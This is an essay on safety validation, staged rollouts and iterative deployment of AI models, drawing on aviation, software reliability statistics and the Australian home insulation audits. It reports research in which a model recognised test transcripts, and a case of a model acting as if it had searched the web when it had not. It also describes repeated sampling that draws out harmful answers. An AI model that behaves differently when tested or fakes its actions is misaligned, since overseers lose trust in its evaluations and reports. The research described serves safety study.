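# Safety validation in organisations that deploy fast, and what it teaches about releasing AI models

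## Validation, incident reporting and recall when products ship early

Any organisation whose product could hurt people has to gather evidence that it is safe, and decide how much to gather before release and how much afterwards. Aircraft makers gather most of it before release. Many software companies have a deploy-fast culture, in which they release a product early and correct it from experience. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, works in much the same way with AI models, and in the autumn of 2026 it was releasing a new or revised model every few weeks. The harm from releasing early depends on what the organisation tested beforehand, how soon it hears of failures, and whether it can still withdraw or repair what people already have.

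### The basic terms

**Validation** means gathering evidence that a product is safe and fit for its real use, whereas verification means checking that it meets its design specification. For example, a company that sells electric bicycles with software-controlled motors can verify that the brakes deliver the force specified in the design document. To validate the bicycle, the company needs evidence that it is safe in real situations, such as when a parent has to stop on a wet hill with a child on the back. A bicycle can pass the brake check and still fail to stop in time on the hill because the design document did not cover those conditions.

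**Exposure** is the amount of use in which a failure could occur. For the bicycles it is kilometres ridden, so a thousand of them stored in garages all winter add almost nothing to it. Two crashes would alarm the company if the bicycles had been ridden ten thousand kilometres in total, but might not if they had been ridden ten million.

In a **staged rollout**, the company releases to a small share of users first and widens the release only if no serious problem appears. For example, it might send new motor software to one bicycle in a hundred and wait two weeks before sending it to the rest.

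An **incident** is an event in which a system caused harm or did something seriously unintended, such as when the motor surges at a crossing and throws the rider. (Legal definitions differ.) A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the motor surges on an empty path and the rider stays on. Both provide much the same information about the fault, but the rider has less reason to report a near miss.

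The company now has two remedies. A **rollback** returns users to an earlier version, for example by restoring last month's software on every bicycle. In a **recall**, the company responds to a safety defect by withdrawing or repairing units already in use, for instance by asking owners to bring in their bicycles for a new battery. A remote software update that repairs a safety defect is also a recall. Recalls can be very large because of shared defects, which are faults present in every copy of a design. A weak battery clip, for example, would affect all forty thousand bicycles.

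**Stop authority** is the power of a named person or body to halt work or operation on safety grounds. A factory inspector has it if she can stop the assembly line without the sales director's approval.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bicycle company's safety case would address the hazards of carrying one adult and one child on public roads, and support each claim with test results.

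The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society will tolerate. That level changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted far more danger in the air than anyone would accept today, and according to the report, their willingness to do so made the aeroplane possible.

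### Two ways to order proof and use

The maker of a new airliner must show a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, that the design meets the safety requirements, and airlines may not carry passengers in it until the regulator has certified it. Engineers in industries like aviation have traditionally followed the V-model, named after a diagram in which the design steps run down one arm of a V and the matching tests run up the other. They first establish what the system must do and which hazards it could create. They then specify, design and build it, and test both the parts and the whole against the requirements. For each hazard, they devise a safeguard and check that the remaining risk is tolerable. This order also makes economic sense because, as the National Academies note, an error found late costs far more to fix than one found during requirements analysis.

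In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Certification alone doesn't explain this safety record, since the industry has also spent decades investigating its crashes. And proof of safety in advance holds only while the system operates in conditions like those its designers had in mind.

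Web software companies mostly release products after limited proof, then monitor and repair them in use. A team writes a small change, runs automatic tests on it, releases it to some users and watches the error rates. If the rates are too high, the team rolls the change back, perhaps within minutes. Engineers call one version of this DevOps because it joins development and operation in a continuous loop. Web companies also test before release, and airlines keep reporting faults long after certification. But when deciding whether to allow a release, an aviation regulator relies on evidence it already has, while a web team relies partly on its ability to notice a fault and undo it.

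Organisations have several reasons, some of them good, to prefer the web team's order. Delay costs money. It can also reduce safety, since a firm that holds back a repair for another month of tests leaves the old fault in use for that month. A company that waits while its rivals release may lose customers, and its restraint may not keep the technology out of use.

The reason most relevant to safety is that some faults show up only in real use. People misread instructions, combine a product with other products and use it in places its makers never considered. Nobody can specify in advance the operating conditions of a product that anyone may use for almost anything. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so officials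 need a system for learning of harms after release.

All these reasons assume that people can bear the harm done while the organisation learns, and that the organisation can undo the fault. Both assumptions hold when a web page fails to load for an hour, but neither holds when a bridge collapses.

### How an AI model reaches the public

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a user's text into a reply. A training program, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better at some task. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Developers of current models add further rounds of training, but they still do not specify the model's behaviour line by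 line. They therefore have little to verify the model against and must rely mostly on validation, running experiments to find out how it behaves.

Developers test the model next, though in practice testing starts during training. Capability tests measure what a model can do, including what it could help a malicious user do. Safety tests measure whether it behaves as its developer intends and whether its safeguards hold. Part of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. More than 70 outside experts helped OpenAI assess the risks of its model GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024).

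OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas and sets two risk thresholds in each: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold might, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the company requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who can hold back a release are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial results.

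The developer usually publishes a system card with the release, describing the test results and the model's safeguards. Some models go first to a limited group. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch in July 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess it. General release follows, and then updates, often in quick succession. Between 22 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, then began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide, and then introduced GPT-6.1 Terra. For Terra, OpenAI published an addendum to the system card of another model, GPT-6 Astra.

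OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that more frequent releases called for "scalable" evaluations, which testers can repeat quickly enough to keep up with releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that the scalable evaluations still work.

A developer's options after release depend heavily on who holds the weights. A hosted model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, block an account, tighten a safeguard, or roll every user back at once. OpenAI gave this control as a reason for offering its models as services. A fault in a hosted model reaches all its users at once, but the developer can also fix it for all of them at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can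 train it further, which may remove the safeguards.

### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI models in a series of steps so that each release informs the safeguards of the next. OpenAI traces the idea to GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced the model but, citing concerns about malicious use, published only a much smaller version. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, with increasingly large versions leading up to the full one. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full model that November. Larger language models had appeared since August, so holding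 GPT-2 back any longer would have achieved little, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

The fullest statement of the reasoning is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which drew press attention in March 2025. OpenAI now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive through a continuous series of ever more useful systems, not in the sudden jump it once expected. If that is right, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Release also gives society time to adapt and brings the benefits sooner. On the earlier view, experience with today's weak systems teaches little about AGI, and it is sensible to treat each model with more caution than it seems to need. The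 argument for release depends on continuity because lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are fairly alike. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the case for iterative deployment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He argued that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, which takes time and cannot happen "in a vacuum", but said that iterative deployment was not meant to be the only safety strategy. He called the old fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had nonetheless led OpenAI to one of its most important discoveries. He was judging with hindsight, and a precaution against a harm that never arrived may still have been reasonable given what the company knew in February 2019.

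OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* made a more practical argument in July 2026. It reported that limited use by the company's own staff had exposed failures in a new model that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It argued that test conditions never quite match real use, so testing needs to be combined with restricted, monitored use and the ability to stop. This argument is much narrower than the claim that general release makes AI safer, and easier to accept.

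The main objection is about the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 statement favours releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI relies on learning from release for only some kinds of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* reserves the strictest treatment for harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and accepts that these may need safeguards before anyone has suffered them. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), where it wanted structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *A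 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows from those two industries and would have developers do risk management work before the final training run. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms call for proof of safety in advance, and how much proof they need.

### Where the evidence comes from

Other industries have faced the same choice, and they offer different kinds of evidence. Statistical theory gives the amount of trouble-free use needed to establish that a failure is rare, and organisational theory suggests when people learn from failures, but neither predicts what managers will do when they face a deadline. Official inquiries are more useful for that, because they trace who knew what, and when. Examples include the inquiries into the home insulation programmes in Australia and Britain, the Wenzhou rail collision in China and the Miami bridge collapse. But inquiries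 follow disasters, and disasters alone cannot show how often haste ends badly. French reactors, SpaceX rockets and COVID-19 vaccines partly correct this, because they were fast programmes that mostly worked.

Crash and recall data for cars that receive software updates come closer to measurement, because investigators can sometimes compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. Software companies publish post-mortems, their own accounts of a failure, its causes and the fixes, and researchers have compared teams that release often with teams that do not. The harm in those cases is usually a loss of service, so they are more useful for studying speed of repair than injury. Records on AI models are the most relevant but the least independent, because the developers write most of them and decide what to include.

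## What testing can show, and when learning from deployment is safe

### What a clean test record proves

A test in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put a ceiling on the rate. Suppose every trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the ceiling is the value of *p* that solves

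(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the **rule of three**: after *n* independent trials with no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the bicycle company's riders brake 3,000 times on a wet hill without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the brakes fail in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such stops. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*.

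Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. But a count of zero is only as reliable as the search for harm that produced it, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked before concluding anything from a lack of reported harm.

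Under the rule of three, proving that something hardly ever fails takes a great deal of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied the formula behind the rule to aircraft software that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years to see a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies side by side.

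Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Cars have a far looser target, but it is still hard to show by testing that they meet it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average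 of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar view in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should put its chance of surviving another *s* hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should give the program a 50% chance of lasting another thousand hours and about a 1% chance of lasting another hundred thousand.

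Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, and a good track record provides less than one might hope. By similar reasoning, a developer whose first *n* products all met their safety target has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of meeting it with the next. After ten harmless AI models in a row, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of falling short, even if all eleven were alike. Littlewood and Strigini thought that assuming such likeness was probably too optimistic for ordinary software. The assumption is weaker still for AI models, because developers build each new one to do things its predecessors could not.

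Cheap computing has since made very long tests affordable. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but noted that the main source of doubt may have changed. A tester who can run millions of simulated trials has to worry about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong makes mistakes.

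### What a staged rollout saves

A chatbot might, once in every 100,000 conversations, wrongly assure a user that two medicines are safe to take together. If the developer tries 10,000 conversations before release, the chance that all of them avoid this mistake is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If they do, the developer can use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations.

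Suppose the public would hold 100 million conversations a day with this chatbot. The developer can release it to everyone or begin with a staged rollout to 1% of conversations. Users report one in every fifty mistakes, and the developer takes six hours after the first report to withdraw the model.

| | Full release | 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average number of mistakes before the first report | 50 | 50 |
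| Time until the first report | 72 minutes | 5 days |
| Mistakes during the six-hour response | 250 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 300 | 52 or 53 |

The rollout prevents most of the harm, and the entire reduction comes during the six hours the developer takes to respond. About 50 mistakes happen before the first report in either case, because each mistake is equally likely to prompt a report however slowly mistakes arrive. Only better reporting reduces that number. If users reported one mistake in five, the totals would fall to about 255 for the full release and 7 or 8 for the rollout.

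One complaint rarely persuades a company to withdraw a product. If the developer waits for five reports, about 250 mistakes happen before the fifth arrives, at either scale. The rollout then only halves the total number of mistakes, from 500 to a little over 250.

The rollout also has to last long enough. Over two days at 1%, about 20 mistakes occur, with a two-in-three chance that nobody reports any. A developer that then releases the model to everyone has gained almost nothing from the rollout. For a 95% chance of at least one report, it has to wait 15 days, until about 150 mistakes have occurred. These figures assume that users report one mistake in fifty, but in practice the developer would not know the rate. Reporting rates are so uncertain that drug safety guidance warns companies against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

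Delayed harm is more dangerous. Suppose the two medicines slowly damage the liver and users feel nothing for thirty days. At full release, about 30,000 people receive the bad advice before anyone falls ill. If the developer holds the rollout at 1% for the whole month, about 300 people receive it. If the developer sees no harm in the first two weeks and then releases the model to everyone, another 16,000 people receive the advice in the remaining sixteen days. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, may have replaced the faulty one before anyone falls ill.

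Some failures are unacceptable even once. At full release, the chatbot makes its first mistake about a minute and a half after launch. Releasing at 1% delays that to nearly two and a half hours, which helps little if the mistake is giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon. A small rollout also can't reveal problems that arise only once everyone has the product, such as thousands of copies of a model selling the same shares at the same moment.

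### Where the arithmetic fails for AI models

The rule of three holds only if each test conversation is a random draw from the conversations the public will later have. This is rarely true of AI models, partly because people keep changing what they use them for. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

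Similarly, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to a request's wording, made without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of a hundred or more.

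Attackers retry requests and look for wordings that work, so their conversations are not a random sample either. Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but when the researchers asked for 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A persistent user can therefore get answers that a normal test would almost never show. If someone finds a wording that works every time and publishes it, the failure rate could jump overnight without any change to the model.

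A model may also behave differently in a test because it can recognise the test. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every category of traditional test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. If it does, running more tests of the same kind makes the tester more confident without giving a more accurate estimate of how the model behaves in real use.

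Finally, *n* drops back to near zero whenever the developer changes the model, even to repair it. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make a program worse to any degree, and that confidence in a fix seems to require running the program for a long time afterwards without seeing it cause a failure.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Researchers have been looking for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses today might succeed once in ten thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability, *q*. Researchers can measure or calculate *q* even when no harmful answer has appeared, and use it to see which requests came closest to causing one.

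The method takes the ten requests with the highest *q* and converts each *q* to a score, −ln(−ln *q*). In many kinds of data, the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit that line to the test results and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. In their experiments on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

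This improves on just counting zero failures, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The method also assumes that the public's requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study changing use, or attackers who adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when the test set lacks some rare kind of request that turns up after release. The paper also describes fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast.

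Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then sample its replies. They weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a hosted model without the developer's help.

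Williams and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the mismatch between tests and real use by having a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the new model's rate in real use. GPT-5.2 was far less likely to classify these simulated conversations as tests than it was to classify traditional tests that way. Across several releases, when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

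It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attributed this to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect they can fix.

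This method can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues noted that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. After release, they had about 700,000 real conversations to examine. Even then, they could count on finding a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations, and the chatbot's mistake about medicines is almost three times rarer than that.

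Later work in 2026 supports this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of rare misbehaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline of sampling until some real examples appear, then fine-tuning the model on them. Developers can now measure failures perhaps a hundred times rarer than their test sets would otherwise reveal, as long as the public's behaviour doesn't change.

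### The dispute over trial and error

Since testing leaves so much unknown, anyone who releases something new will learn partly from its failures. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about when that is acceptable.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", his term for the demand that nobody try anything until they can prove it harmless. In his view, danger and safety usually come from the same things. A drug that injures a few patients may save many others, and a ban prevents both. He also argued that regulators cannot predict which of the many imaginable dangers will prove real, and that spending money on the wrong ones leaves less for the real ones. He put more trust in resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, which he thought societies acquire by making small mistakes and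 correcting them. He accepted that prevention makes sense when a danger is likely and well understood.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives a modern version of the argument. Driverless cars that go on sale before they match the average human driver might reach that level sooner with experience on the road, and so save more lives overall. But their crashes could turn the public against the technology and stop the industry.

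Wildavsky was partly answering the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued in his writing on nuclear power that trial and error is suitable only when the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them at once. A leak of radioactive waste might harm people for years before anyone noticed. The harm in the chatbot example was also delayed, so two quiet weeks were no evidence of safety.

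Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse took a middle position in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They asked why the United States had so far avoided disaster from several hazardous technologies, including toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering. They concluded that regulators and scientists had usually set limits first, assuming the worst might happen, then tested the most worrying possibilities, and only then adjusted the limits based on experience, rather than relying on simple trial and error.

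Genetic engineering is the clearest example. Leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments in 1974, and US guidelines in 1976 banned the riskiest work and required laboratories to contain the rest. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as tests and experience showed less danger than they had feared. Wildavsky's supporters could argue that the limits delayed useful research unnecessarily. Morone and Woodhouse could answer that nobody knew in 1974 how great the danger was, and that finding out justified the delay. However, their evidence is weakened by the fact that they studied catastrophes that had not happened, so they could not easily separate good strategy from good luck.

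Engineers often recommend something similar. In Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on the safety of aircraft and automated cars, advises developers to start with rigorous simulation, then deploy in a limited area and use what they learn to improve the simulations before expanding.

All of these writers assume that organisations learn from their errors, but two sociologists gave reasons to doubt it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow studied systems such as nuclear plants, whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for operators to step in. Small faults in these systems sometimes combine in ways nobody has foreseen. Fixing the causes of one accident may do little to prevent the next, which will come from a different combination. Each added safety device also gives the system more parts that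 can interact. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk.

Diane Vaughan examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the designers had never intended the seals to be damaged. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers grew more willing to accept the risk. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard because nothing terrible has followed from it. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed, killing seven astronauts. The shuttle had flown 24 times before, but by the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible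 with a failure rate as high as one in eight. The damaged seals were near misses that should have counted as evidence of danger.

Commercial airliners are about as reliable as regulators require, although no test could have shown this in advance. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the industry's own guidance on certifying aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence.

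John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's reliability comes mainly from stable designs with long service, and that certification tests get too much of the credit. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, so each new model inherits most of its design from aircraft that have already flown for millions of hours. After an accident, investigators find out why it happened, and the lesson applies to the next model because the designs are so similar. In 1988, for example, a large section of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, killing a flight attendant. Many tiny cracks in the metal had joined up in a way that engineers' tests and calculations had not led them to expect, and the industry changed how it maintains ageing aircraft.

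If Downer is right, another industry cannot match aviation's safety record just by copying its paperwork. It also needs many units in service and designs that change little, and Downer argues that nuclear reactors have neither. His explanation is hard to test because aviation also has strict regulators and unusually thorough investigators, and their effects are hard to separate. But it fits the statistics. Littlewood and Strigini had likewise suggested that a product could become extremely reliable through a series of small improvements, if its makers left each version in service long enough to build up a convincing record. They were less hopeful about software, because programmers on some large systems had eventually reached a point where a fix was as likely to do harm as good.

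### Conditions for learning safely from deployment

Together, the arithmetic and these arguments suggest six conditions under which an organisation can safely learn from deployment:

1. The first exposure is small enough that the public could bear every failure in it, including those that nobody reports.
2. The organisation detects failures fast compared with the pace at which it widens the release, and each stage lasts longer than harm takes to appear.
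3. Users and staff report honestly, and managers treat near misses as warnings.
4. A named person or body has stop authority and has decided in advance which findings would lead to a halt.
5. The organisation can reverse the release and repair the harm.
6. The design changes slowly enough for experience with it to accumulate.

One clear advantage AI developers have over aircraft makers is that their products gather exposure very quickly. Even at 1%, the imaginary chatbot holds 3 million conversations in three days. If the developer could detect every failure, three days without one would put the failure rate below 1 in a million. Poor reporting removes much of this advantage. If users report only a fraction *r* of failures, *n* conversations with no reports put the ceiling on the failure rate at 3/(*rn*). If users report one failure in fifty, three days without a report show only that the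 rate is below 1 in 20,000. If the harm takes a year to appear, the developer has to wait a year, however many conversations the chatbot holds.

Some of the conditions also conflict. A smaller release produces reports more slowly, so a developer that limits exposure may wait days for a warning that a full release would have produced within hours. The developer can shorten the wait by looking for failures itself. An automatic monitor that caught half of the chatbot's mistakes would raise its first alarm after about two of them, or roughly five hours into the 1% rollout. Repairs also conflict with stability, because each one removes a known fault but makes earlier experience a less reliable guide. Rolling back to a version with a long record avoids that problem, if the older version does not have the same fault.

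Reversibility is the hardest condition to replace. A developer can withdraw a chatbot within hours, but it cannot make someone forget instructions for a weapon, and it cannot withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. The other conditions make such harms less frequent but don't undo them. When even one such harm would be intolerable, the developer needs evidence of safety before release. If testing cannot provide that evidence, the developer has to limit what the model can do or who can use it.

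## Audits of rushed home insulation programmes in Australia and Britain

In February 2009 the Australian government offered to pay for ceiling insulation in more than two million homes, to create jobs quickly during the global financial crisis and to save energy. A year later, after four young installers had died, it closed the Home Insulation Program and began inspecting homes that had been insulated under it. The fullest official accounts are the Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010) and the 2014 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the barrister Ian Hanger.

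### Five months to design a national programme

On a Friday afternoon in late January 2009, the prime minister's department telephoned two officials in the environment department and gave them until Monday to design and cost the scheme. It told them not to consult the insulation industry. According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case based largely on the Royal Commission's report and evidence, the officials proposed spreading the work over five years and starting region by region, so that the department could test and improve the scheme before going nationwide. Large companies would win regional contracts, train the installers and be responsible for their safety.

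The proposed five-year programme was in effect a staged rollout. The Australian National Audit Office found that the government had rejected it because it was too slow to stimulate the economy. Padula adds that a committee of senior ministers discussed the proposal in late January, but that apparently nobody told them the environment department preferred five years.

The prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced the programme on 3 February. Householders could have insulation fitted at once and claim back up to A$1,600, and the main phase would start on 1 July. The environment department therefore had about five months to design the A$2.8 billion programme while already paying claims.

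Australia's home insulation trade was small and lightly regulated before the programme expanded it. About 200 firms insulated some 70,000 existing homes a year. Only South Australia licensed them. Elsewhere, a new installer needed little more than a general construction safety certificate, which took about an hour to earn online. Roof spaces are dark, hot and full of old wiring. Most installers used bulk materials such as glass wool, but some used reflective foil, which is aluminium bonded to paper or plastic. Aluminium conducts electricity, so a metal staple driven through the foil into a live cable can electrify the sheet.

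Officials heard about this danger in mid-February, at their first meeting with the industry. Peter Ruz, who represented glass wool manufacturers, mentioned three people in New Zealand who had died in 2007 while stapling foil under their floors. He wrote to the department about it the next day. Glass wool competed with foil, and Kevin Keeffe, the official in charge, was wary of manufacturers criticising each other's products. Keeffe also thought the New Zealand cases were different because those people were untrained householders working under floors, whereas Australian installers would work in ceilings for licensed firms, with compulsory training and supervision.

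At a meeting on 31 March, officials responsible for the stimulus proposed dropping the regional contracts because tendering would take too long and might shut out new firms. Householders would choose their own installer instead. The department also accepted weaker training rules. When the main phase began, only supervisors had to show competence, and they could do so with industry experience or an approved trade qualification. Two of Keeffe's reasons for discounting the New Zealand deaths no longer applied, but foil remained eligible.

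### Relying on audits that were not ready

In April 2009 the department's risk assessment listed 18 extreme or high risks. The Australian National Audit Office noted that officials had identified problems with quality, fire and safety, fraud and their own capacity before the main phase began. State agencies also warned the department that month that such a large programme would attract unskilled installers. But the official coordinating the stimulus wanted less red tape and an early start. The department left out many of the controls it would normally have applied before work began, and planned to catch bad installers by auditing them afterwards.

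Hanger, however, found that the government had failed until very late to identify and manage the risk of injury or death to installers. The two findings are compatible, because a list of risks can include safety and still leave out the danger to installers. The consultant who ran the risk assessment told the Royal Commission that she had concentrated on risks to the national government, which "cannot manage a risk for someone else".

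In the early phase, the department reimbursed householders after assessing their claims, and it paid 73,005 rebates this way. From 1 July it paid installers directly, which was faster but let an installer submit any number of claims. Householders who paid nothing had little reason to question the work, and few could have judged it by looking into the roof. The department made 1.16 million payments for the 31 weeks of the main phase, so installers were insulating about as many homes every fortnight as they previously had in a year. The number of registered firms reached 10,834.

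Most of the auditing began only in mid-August, just as claims started to run well above the forecast. The department did not reach its planned staffing until December, and by then it had lost control of the volume of claims and complaints. By March 2010 inspectors had checked 13,808 roofs, little more than 1% of the total, and found deficiencies in about 29% of them, ranging from minor quality defects to serious dangers. Even so, only 0.7% of the department's removals of installers from its register were for breaking the programme's rules.

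Faults this common are easy to find. If 29% of roofs were deficient, inspecting ten at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one deficient roof (1 − 0.71¹⁰). A few hundred random inspections in July would have given the department a good estimate of the rate. Unlike the rare software failures that testers miss, these faults required only inspectors who were ready on the first day and managers who could act on what they found.

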